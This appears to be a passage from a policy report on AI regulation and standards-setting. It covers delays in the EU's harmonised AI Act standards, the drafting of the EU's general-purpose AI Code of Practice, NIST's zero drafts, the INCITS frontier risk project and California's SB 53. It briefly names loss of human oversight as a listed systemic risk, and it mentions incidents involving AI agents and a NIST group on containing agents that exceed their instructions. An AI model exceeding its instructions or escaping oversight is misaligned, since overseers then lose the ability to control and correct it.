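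By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC were saying the standards would not be ready until 2026. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded that the standards were not mandatory and that the Commission might offer temporary alternatives, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The amended request moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to implement the standards.

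In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards set a later target, the fourth quarter of 2026, and adopted what they called exceptional measures to reach it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes:

- A small drafting group, made up of experts already active in JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
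- If a draft passed the public enquiry, the bodies could publish it without the usual formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The experts had heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. He saw a tension between speed and broad consensus. The measures weaken the members' position. An expert outside the drafting group can comment on a nearly finished text but has less chance to shape it, and someone who finds a mistake during the enquiry may see it published anyway. A mistake matters more in a harmonised standard than in most others, because companies could rely on the flawed text when dealing with regulators until a new version replaced it.

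CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measures were temporary. They also said JTC 21 had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. But wide participation early in a project does not make up for members losing influence over the final wording.

### One standard in force, others still due

JTC 21 sent the quality management draft, prEN 18286, to enquiry first, on 30 October 2025, and national bodies could comment until January 2026. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have used the shortcut for this draft. About five months passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the vote, which suggests roughly how much time the shortcut could save.

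CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, and published it that month as EN 18286:2026. It sets out how providers should set up and maintain a quality management system, including documentation and controls over a system's whole life cycle. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October. The presumption covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its data are good enough and its system is accurate enough.

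None of the other main standards had been confirmed as published by early December 2026. They include an overall framework for trustworthiness and standards on risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment, datasets, bias and computer vision. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the first standard in July, described risk management, cybersecurity and logging as areas that later standards would cover. JTC 21 is also preparing a report on how the standards fit together, which will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

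Even if CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining texts by the end of the year, providers will have to wait for the Commission's review. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after its adoption. At the same pace, a standard adopted at the end of December would not take legal effect until about the end of March 2027.

### How the delay became a reason to postpone the law

As originally passed, the Act would have applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. On that date, no standard gave a presumption of conformity. EU legislators avoided the problem by changing the dates through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

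| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main argument for the change was that providers would otherwise have had to meet requirements whose technical details nobody had finished, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains. Another reason was that many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready. The Parliament and the member states broadly agreed on the new dates by March 2026, but their talks broke down in April over how the Act should apply to products that already had their own safety laws.

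Still, legislators could have kept the original deadlines without the standards. As Regnier had said, providers could comply without them, though with more effort. The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if suitable standards were not available. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Postponement was easier for companies and regulators, but it left people affected by high-risk systems without the Act's protection for another 12 to 16 months.

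The later start date also gives companies more time to introduce systems that may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, those rules generally do not apply to a system already in service on the start date unless its design later changes significantly.

### Why the standards were late

The original timetable was probably unrealistic. The Commission allowed 23 months for JTC 21 to cover ten areas, and for more than half of that time the Act was not final. ISO and IEC now allow 36 months for one ordinary standard. JTC 21 is also unusually large, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Its secretariat said that many of them were new to writing standards and that including different views took time. Adding more civil society groups may slow the committee further at first, unless someone pays to train and support the newcomers.

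The novelty of the subject is also a convincing explanation for the delay. Smith says the Commission asked for standards in areas that had no established good practice to write down. The problems officials found in February 2025 fit this account, since a committee that does not yet know how to measure something will struggle to decide how detailed the requirement should be. But complexity does not fully explain the delay, because EU standards on much simpler subjects have also been late. The revision of the European cement standard, for example, has taken more than a decade.

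Disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard. The committee approved the project only in October 2024 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), 17 months after the Commission's request. The dispute accounts for much of that time, though some experts may also have wanted to see the final law. JTC 21 then produced a draft for enquiry in only 12 months, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard nine months later. That is a respectable pace for a committee of this size. The dispute cannot explain why six other drafts were even further behind.

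The evidence for deliberate slowing is much weaker. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were causing delays on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The investigation doesn't name a company that did this or cite a document showing such a plan. The companies' incentives were also mixed. When the group published its findings in January 2025, the high-risk rules were still due in August 2026. A company that held up the standards risked having to meet the same requirements without a presumption of conformity, although a company with a large legal department would have coped with this better than a small firm.

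Those incentives changed once legislators began to treat missing standards as a reason to postpone the rules. A company that wanted a postponement could then benefit from a slow committee, much as advertisers had benefited when the Do Not Track talks failed. But most of the delay had already happened by then. The long argument over ISO/IEC 42001 does not show whether companies intended to cause delay, because a company that sincerely wanted one standard for all its markets would have argued for it just as hard.

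## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: a text written by appointed experts

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable AI models, rather than waiting for a standards committee like JTC 21. The experts wrote it in about nine months. Companies could comment on the drafts but not vote on them, and each company then had to decide whether to sign the final code.

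### Why the Act provides for a code

The AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

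The Act does not explain how to do most of this. For example, it requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods but does not name any. JTC 21's standards do not fill this gap because they cover only high-risk systems. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and their 11 co-authors described the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

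A provider that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than other methods. But signing gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards, and the experts wrote in their drafts that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

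### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, selected the chairs and vice-chairs. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office looked for expertise, independence (including no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

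Nine of the experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the essay on standards for advanced AI with O'Keefe and Leung.

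More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The AI Office provided legal advice.

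The work began in October 2024 and moved quickly. The experts published the first draft in November, with comments due by the 28th. The second draft followed on 19 December, and participants had until 15 January to respond. The third came out on 11 March 2025, about a month later than planned. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the final Code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, just over three weeks before the rules began to apply.

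The drafting process had no blocking vote like the one ISO's rules allow, so a company that disliked a requirement had to persuade the authors to change it. The authors explained many of their changes in boxes alongside the second draft. These showed readers which objections had affected the text, though only by the authors' own account. The authors also warned that they had left some passages unchanged only because they had not had time to reconsider them.

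The appointed experts drew on the Act, company practice and earlier voluntary agreements. In one of these, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, leading developers had promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The Code also centred on such a framework, called the Safety and Security Framework, in which a provider describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Companies that had kept their promise therefore already had something similar, which probably made the first draft easier for them to accept than an entirely new design.

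### External evaluation

In the first draft, the experts wanted providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The AI Office or a suitable outside organisation could do the testing. The experts asked participants to suggest what would make an evaluator suitable and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

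Providers raised the same concern about immaturity. They also said external assessment might be burdensome and unnecessary, and feared that requiring it would amount to a system of prior approval. Some companies and groups wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft.

The experts kept external assessment in the second draft, but limited it to two situations:

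- the provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market;
- the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

This test applied to each risk separately. Suppose a new model could find software flaws better than any model on the EU market, but had no more knowledge of biological weapons than existing models. The provider would need an outside assessor for the cyber risk but could assess the biological risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could also assess the cyber risk internally, as long as it explained why in its report to the AI Office.

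The authors also responded to the fear of prior approval. The report would be due only when the provider released the model, and the provider could reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded its disagreement. But an assessor who found a serious danger could not have stopped the release.

Few participants objected to outside testing after release, and the authors added detail on it. They wanted providers to give researchers a "safe harbour", meaning protection from legal or financial consequences if they tested a model in good faith and followed agreed rules. One suggested performance indicator was giving independent assessors access within 30 days of a formal request.

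The third draft dropped these performance indicators but still called for independent experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, according to techUK (2025). Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* (2025) reports that technology trade bodies continued to complain about "burdensome" external assessments. The AI Office still asked providers about independent external evaluation, among other subjects, in its first formal questions in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

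### The list of systemic risks

The experts first listed six risks for providers to look for when evaluating a model, and revised the list a month later.

| First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Kept, with a focus on large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Kept |
| Loss of control | Renamed loss of human oversight |
| Automated AI research and development | Merged into loss of human oversight |
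| Persuasion and manipulation | Narrowed to large-scale, harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Kept, but without intentional misuse |

Providers also had to consider risks outside the main list, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. A provider must treat every risk on the main list as systemic, but has more discretion over the others.

The drafters later removed discrimination from the main list of risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the digital rights group that took part in the Do Not Track talks, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft's selected risks included neither discrimination nor harm to privacy. CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and that its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning of the law, mention both kinds of harm.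 The consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the list of risks in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

There is a reasonable case for treating discrimination differently. In the second draft, the experts had already considered whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess a risk. A provider can test whether its model helps people make a weapon, but whether a hiring tool discriminates also depends on how another company built and used the tool. CDT's legal argument is still strong, because a risk that is hard for a provider to assess can fall within the Act's definition.

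Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, was concerned instead that the drafters were defining some risks without an established scientific consensus. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it argued that companies should share their evaluation results to help address this problem. It was disappointed that the drafters had encouraged large companies to do so in the second draft but had backtracked in the third.

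The Commission has since used the Code's main risk categories in describing the law. In August 2026, it named weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also listed threats to fundamental rights, which supports CDT's reading of the Act but doesn't mean providers must test for discrimination in the same way as for cyber offence.

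### Incident reporting

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In the first draft of the Code, the experts added near misses, where serious harm almost happened. A near miss might be a cyberattack on a power station that a model helped plan but the operator stopped in time. Such reports could warn the AI Office of a problem before anyone was hurt.

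Participants were positive about incident reporting but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how providers should find one. The second draft suggested checking user logs, press and police reports, and research by outsiders. It also stated that reporting an incident would not be an admission of wrongdoing, which removed one reason for a company not to report.

The experts made near-miss reporting optional, however. They also told providers to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths, serious injuries, damage to property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. They left out another category in the Act's definition of a serious incident, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. As with the list of risks, they gave more attention to physical and security harms than to harms that are difficult to trace to one model.

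Incident reporting remains one of the main subjects of the published chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Leaving it out would have been difficult because the Act requires it.

### The complaint about privileged access

Campaigners against corporate lobbying complained that model providers had privileged access to the experts drafting the code. Providers did have their own meetings early in the process, and the experts cited the results of a provider workshop as a source for the first draft. BEUC thanked the organisers for a workshop with civil society groups, but it took place on 24 March 2025, almost two weeks after the third draft appeared. BEUC acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes by then.

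Academics and civil society groups could join the working groups, and all participants could submit comments. The Act also allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and other groups may support the process. Inviting providers makes practical sense because they know which tests they can run and will have to carry out the requirements.

That explains why the authors met providers, but not why the workshops had to be separate or so early. It is less clear how much the workshops affected the text. The authors wrote that they had made changes on external assessment to address providers' concerns, but providers could have raised those concerns in the working groups or in writing. The authors also kept a requirement that some providers wanted to make voluntary. The complaint is therefore more convincing as evidence that opportunities were unequal than as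 evidence that the companies controlled the text.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

Unusually, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act on those two subjects.

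Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025), so Meta could have signed only some of them, as xAI did two weeks later.

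The Code directly addresses the complaint that it exceeds the law. A passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) presents the Code as guidance for meeting existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is formally correct, because signing is voluntary and a company that doesn't sign has only the duties in the Act.

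Kaplan's complaint is stronger when applied to particular measures. For example, the Act's article on systemic risk requires providers to evaluate their models, but not to use outside evaluators. The drafters based the Code's measure on outside evaluators partly on their interpretation of a recital. But any code that turns a general duty into practical steps must add detail, and a company that disagrees with the drafters' choices can propose another way to meet the duty.

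How much freedom this gives Meta depends on what the AI Office accepts. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, concludes that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code also sets a benchmark for companies that rejected it.

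This makes refusal less useful than it was for the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks. By refusing, Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance, and it still has to meet the Act's requirements. The number of signatories is therefore good evidence that companies preferred the Code to proving compliance on their own, but weaker evidence that they would have accepted the same safety measures without a law.

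### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the general-purpose rules applied but the AI Office could not enforce them. Mätzler describes the Office's approach that year as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines.

The office sent its first formal information requests later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.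 If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

The Commission also began to talk publicly about stronger measures. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the Act allowed the Commission to respond. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers needed to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce a recall.

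Formal standards for these models are much less advanced. According to the European Commission, the AI Act standards under development in May 2026 still focused on high-risk systems. The experts had already become more cautious about the transition to formal standards by their second draft. They first wrote that the Code "serves as a bridge" to harmonised standards, then only that it "may serve" as one.

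The AI Office is still settling what the Code requires, in meetings with the companies that signed it. For now, these companies discuss how to apply the Code in a Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained that information about how people use a model can form part of a provider's risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It also said that providers may use the clauses on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other models already pose, only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence.

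## The US frontier AI risk standard and NIST's first drafts

In the EU, the AI Office appointed the people who wrote the Code of Practice. The United States has stayed closer to its usual method. A private standards organisation has begun a standard on the risks of frontier AI, and NIST is writing two broader drafts for standards bodies to take over. By the end of July 2026, neither effort had produced a finished text.

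### A new project at INCITS

On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (INCITS 594202x). INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is an organisation that ANSI accredits to write American standards. Its AI committee, INCITS/AI, also represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI.

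According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard will cover the whole process of managing risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. ANSI did not identify the proposer, the base draft or the members of the group. It also gave no target date, and the "202x" in the project number is only a placeholder for the year of publication.

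Less than a week later, ANSI (2026) advertised a conference session on the "newly approved framework". INCITS had almost certainly approved the project, not a text, since ANSI had just said that the group "will develop" the framework and was still looking for contributors.

INCITS announces new projects through ANSI and releases its drafts for public review, according to its *Standards Information*, so people outside the group will be able to comment before the standard is final. But they may find, as the banks did with TLS 1.3, that changing a nearly finished draft is much harder than influencing the first one.

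### The Frontier Model Forum's role

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. At its launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would play "a vital role in coordinating best practices", according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum is a non-profit, but it depends on industry support and its member firms' expertise.

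The Forum has been prominent in the INCITS project from the start. ANSI's announcement quoted Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS/AI, and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. ANSI also chose Meserole to moderate the session on the project at its July summit in Denver. The other speakers were Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman of the University of California, Berkeley.

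ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the programme for that session, gives the best clue to the source of the text. It describes the framework as drawing on "the risk management processes published by leading developers". Most of these processes are in documents called frontier AI frameworks, in which a developer typically names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each one, and explains what it will do if a model crosses it. For example, a developer might decide that it must guard a model more closely and block certain requests if the model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

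Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions of these frameworks in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum has since listed 12 developers with published frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It has also written a series of technical reports on how to design and apply them. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that the frameworks, unlike ordinary risk management, have to prepare for capabilities and risks that do not exist yet.

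The standard has no public draft, so these reports can be compared only with the scope that ANSI announced. The Frontier Model Forum describes its own priorities in *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House.

| | INCITS project | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The most advanced general-purpose AI | Frontier AI |
| Main risks | Public safety and security, including cyber and biological threats | National security and public safety, mainly cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
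| Reason for special treatment | Frontier AI may introduce distinct risks | Conventional risk management may not be adequate for some severe risks |
| Source material | Risk processes that leading developers have published | Developers' frameworks and member firms' expertise |

The overlap suggests that the Forum's work influenced the proposal. It does not show that the Forum wrote the base draft, because the developers' frameworks are public and anyone could have started from them. Whoever wrote the draft, a standard built on these documents would require relatively little of companies that already follow one of them, as the EU Code does.

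### What the group will have to decide

The frameworks differ enough that the group cannot simply combine them. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic relied far more than most on numerical benchmarks. If the standard required benchmark scores, xAI and Magic would have to change less than the others. If it let each developer choose its own measures, all of them could comply, but outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

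Speakers in Denver discussed a related problem, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). Insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes from past crashes, but there is no such record for many of the disasters that frontier developers worry about. The speakers considered whether capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for the missing data. In threat modelling, a developer works out the steps an attacker would need to take and tests whether the model makes any of them easier. This is sensible when there are no past cases to count, but the result depends on whether the developer has identified the right steps.

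They also discussed how abstract the standard should be. A rule that developers must set a threshold for severe cyber risk would still make sense after several generations of models, whereas a maximum score on a named test could be out of date within months. But the abstract rule would let each company decide for itself how much risk was acceptable, a weakness critics also found in UL 4600. Developers also update and retrain their systems, so an assessor's approval may not apply to the version people are using a few months later.

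In its summary of the day, ANSI stressed that risk assessment is an established practice and that much of the work is adding AI to organisations' existing management systems. In June, it had promised a "specialized, fit-for-purpose framework". The group could do both, but the more it relies on ordinary management systems, the weaker the case for a separate frontier standard.

### How NIST makes a zero draft

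Dunietz leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, which runs a project called Zero Drafts. NIST began the project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards were taking too long and that too few kinds of people were helping to write them. A larger committee usually takes longer to agree, so NIST consults widely before the formal process begins, when people who cannot spend years on a committee can still email comments on a draft.

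The NIST project page describes the steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most, what each should cover and what existing material it should use.
2. It chooses a topic and publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. It collects comments and writes a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

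NIST offered four topics and chose testing and documentation for the pilot. It set aside a guide to the parts of an AI system and a draft on technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. It also adjusted the scope of the chosen topics to reduce overlap with standards others were already writing.

NIST plans to give the testing draft to INCITS/AI, which could then propose it to SC 42. Other countries would have to accept the project under the ISO/IEC voting rules, and their experts could rewrite the text. NIST says that after the handover it will have no more influence than a typical contributor, but passages that no one contests could survive unchanged. A thorough draft also gives the proposer an advantage over rivals who bring only an outline.

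### The testing pilot

In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, terms that AI developers often use loosely. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses evaluation as the general term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. Testing is a method of evaluation that measures a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure.

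Suppose a hospital buys a system to summarise patients' records. An evaluator might test the system by running 1,000 records through it and counting the omissions. The supplier could verify that every summary lists the patient's medicines, as the contract requires. The hospital would still have to validate the system by finding out whether the summaries help its own doctors. A system could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its summaries were complete but too long to read during an emergency.

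The outline proposes a framework for choosing among methods without requiring any particular one. NIST says the field is changing too quickly for a detailed technical standard, and it has put most of the methods in an appendix. It asked commenters whether this structure was right, whether its definitions were consistent, and whether any content was not ready for standardisation.

One of NIST's main warnings is that many results will be probabilistic. For example, an agent that fails dangerously in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no such failures in 300 runs, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A test of 300 runs with no dangerous failures is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But a system with a rate just under 1% could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day if it handled a million tasks a day, and the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the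 real ones.

NIST also points out that evaluation is harder when a company builds a product on someone else's model. The model's developer may not know how customers will use it, and customers have less technical information about it than the developer, so neither can do the whole evaluation alone. Results may also go out of date when the system or its surroundings change.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sent NIST its comments on 12 September 2025, the last day for input on the first draft. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum agreed with NIST that rigorous testing was essential for trust in AI, and said it was drawing on its member firms' expertise and the consensus it had developed through its technical work. The Forum has also supported the INCITS project.

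On 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the comment deadline, NIST still listed the testing project as an outline. There was no new text to show which suggestions it had accepted.

### The documentation pilot

NIST has made more progress on documentation. In July 2026 it released a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft has templates for describing models and datasets consistently, with advice on common difficulties. NIST hopes it will be especially useful to organisations that lack the resources to design their own templates. The templates list information that a developer should or could include, so the draft would leave developers considerable discretion even if a standards body adopted it unchanged.

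The purpose of the draft has changed since the previous year, when NIST's notice about the testing outline described the coming documentation text as a way to improve "transparency among AI actors", such as the companies that build and deploy a system. The 2026 version is for public documents. A developer may give a business customer information under a confidentiality agreement that it would not publish, so public templates could inform more people but may have to leave out details that a customer needs.

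Businesses have commercial reasons to want such documents. At the Denver summit, Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI research, measurement and standards division, presented slides quoting companies' comments to the White House about the agency's work. In one, Salesforce supported giving businesses a way to demonstrate their efforts to develop trusted AI. NIST probably chose favourable comments for its own presentation, but a commercial motive is plausible for a company that sells software to other businesses.

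NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September and said that the next revision might be the last. It had not handed either pilot to a standards body by 30 July 2026.

It is not yet clear whether the project saves time. NIST published its first full draft 16 months after announcing the project. ISO and IEC allow another 36 months for a formal project, so NIST's project will save time only if starting with a better text helps committees finish early. The UL 4600 panel finished quickly from an existing draft, but it was a single panel of experts, while a text in SC 42 needs the support of many countries.

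### Advice from inside the consortium

NIST gets advice on the drafts through emails, listening sessions, an AI standards coordination group and the NIST AI Consortium, according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. The consortium is a group of companies, universities and other organisations that work with the agency. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members, and had grown to about 280 by May 2026. NIST then renamed it and gave it six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One group works on testing and evaluation, and another on documentation cards (short descriptions of a model or dataset). Both subjects closely match those of the two pilots.

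Any organisation with relevant technical skills can apply to join. NIST (2026) said it would choose new members on a first-come, first-served basis and require each to sign a cooperative research agreement. These requirements are less demanding than ANSI's rules for a voting committee, because NIST does not have to balance the interests of developers and users. That is reasonable for a group that only gives advice, though its advice may still affect the draft that a balanced committee receives later.

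The public also can't easily see who influenced what. NIST places emailed comments on the public record, but FedScoop reported that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. A company could therefore argue in a task group for a change without the public knowing.

Frontier developers may have more influence on NIST's guidance than on its zero drafts. By October 2026, the consortium included Task Group 8, which covers monitoring and containing AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that its members commented on the federal advice for handling agents that exceed their instructions. NIST plans to use the group for discussions among organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST can publish guidance without waiting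 for a standards body to vote on it.

### California's reference to standards

Developers of frontier models now have a legal reason to follow this work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

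This clause is weak on its own because it requires companies only to describe their approach, and a developer could explain that it considered a standard and decided against it. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, so following a standard does not prove that a company has met the law's other requirements.

The clause matters more because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer writes in its framework that it follows a particular standard and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary standard could therefore become enforceable against a company that had promised to use it, which also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

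The Forum's technical reports are a natural candidate for "industry-consensus best practices", since leading developers helped produce them. A finished INCITS standard would be a stronger reference, because a recognised body would have approved it after consulting people outside the industry. That may be one reason the Forum supports the project, although it was already publishing reports on frontier frameworks before SB 53 became law.

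There is little evidence so far that the clause has changed what developers do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework links its measures to both California's SB 53 and the EU Code, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework defines systemic risk partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, the same figures that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. This suggests that the law influenced the framework's definitions, but it does not show that OpenAI adopted any standard because of the clause.

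The clause's effect may depend on how strictly California reads the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. They say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The clause would have much more force if the regulator asked developers to explain why they had rejected a relevant standard than if it accepted a general statement of support.

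Other governments may go further. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants Congress to have the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. Someone would have to write those standards. The INCITS text could supply some of the content, as could the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that leading developers are planning.

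## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: developers plan their own body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a self-regulatory organisation provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Such organisations set rules for their own industry and may enforce them, with or without government supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that SAFA would have no government supervisor and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator's claim that it launched in October remains unconfirmed.

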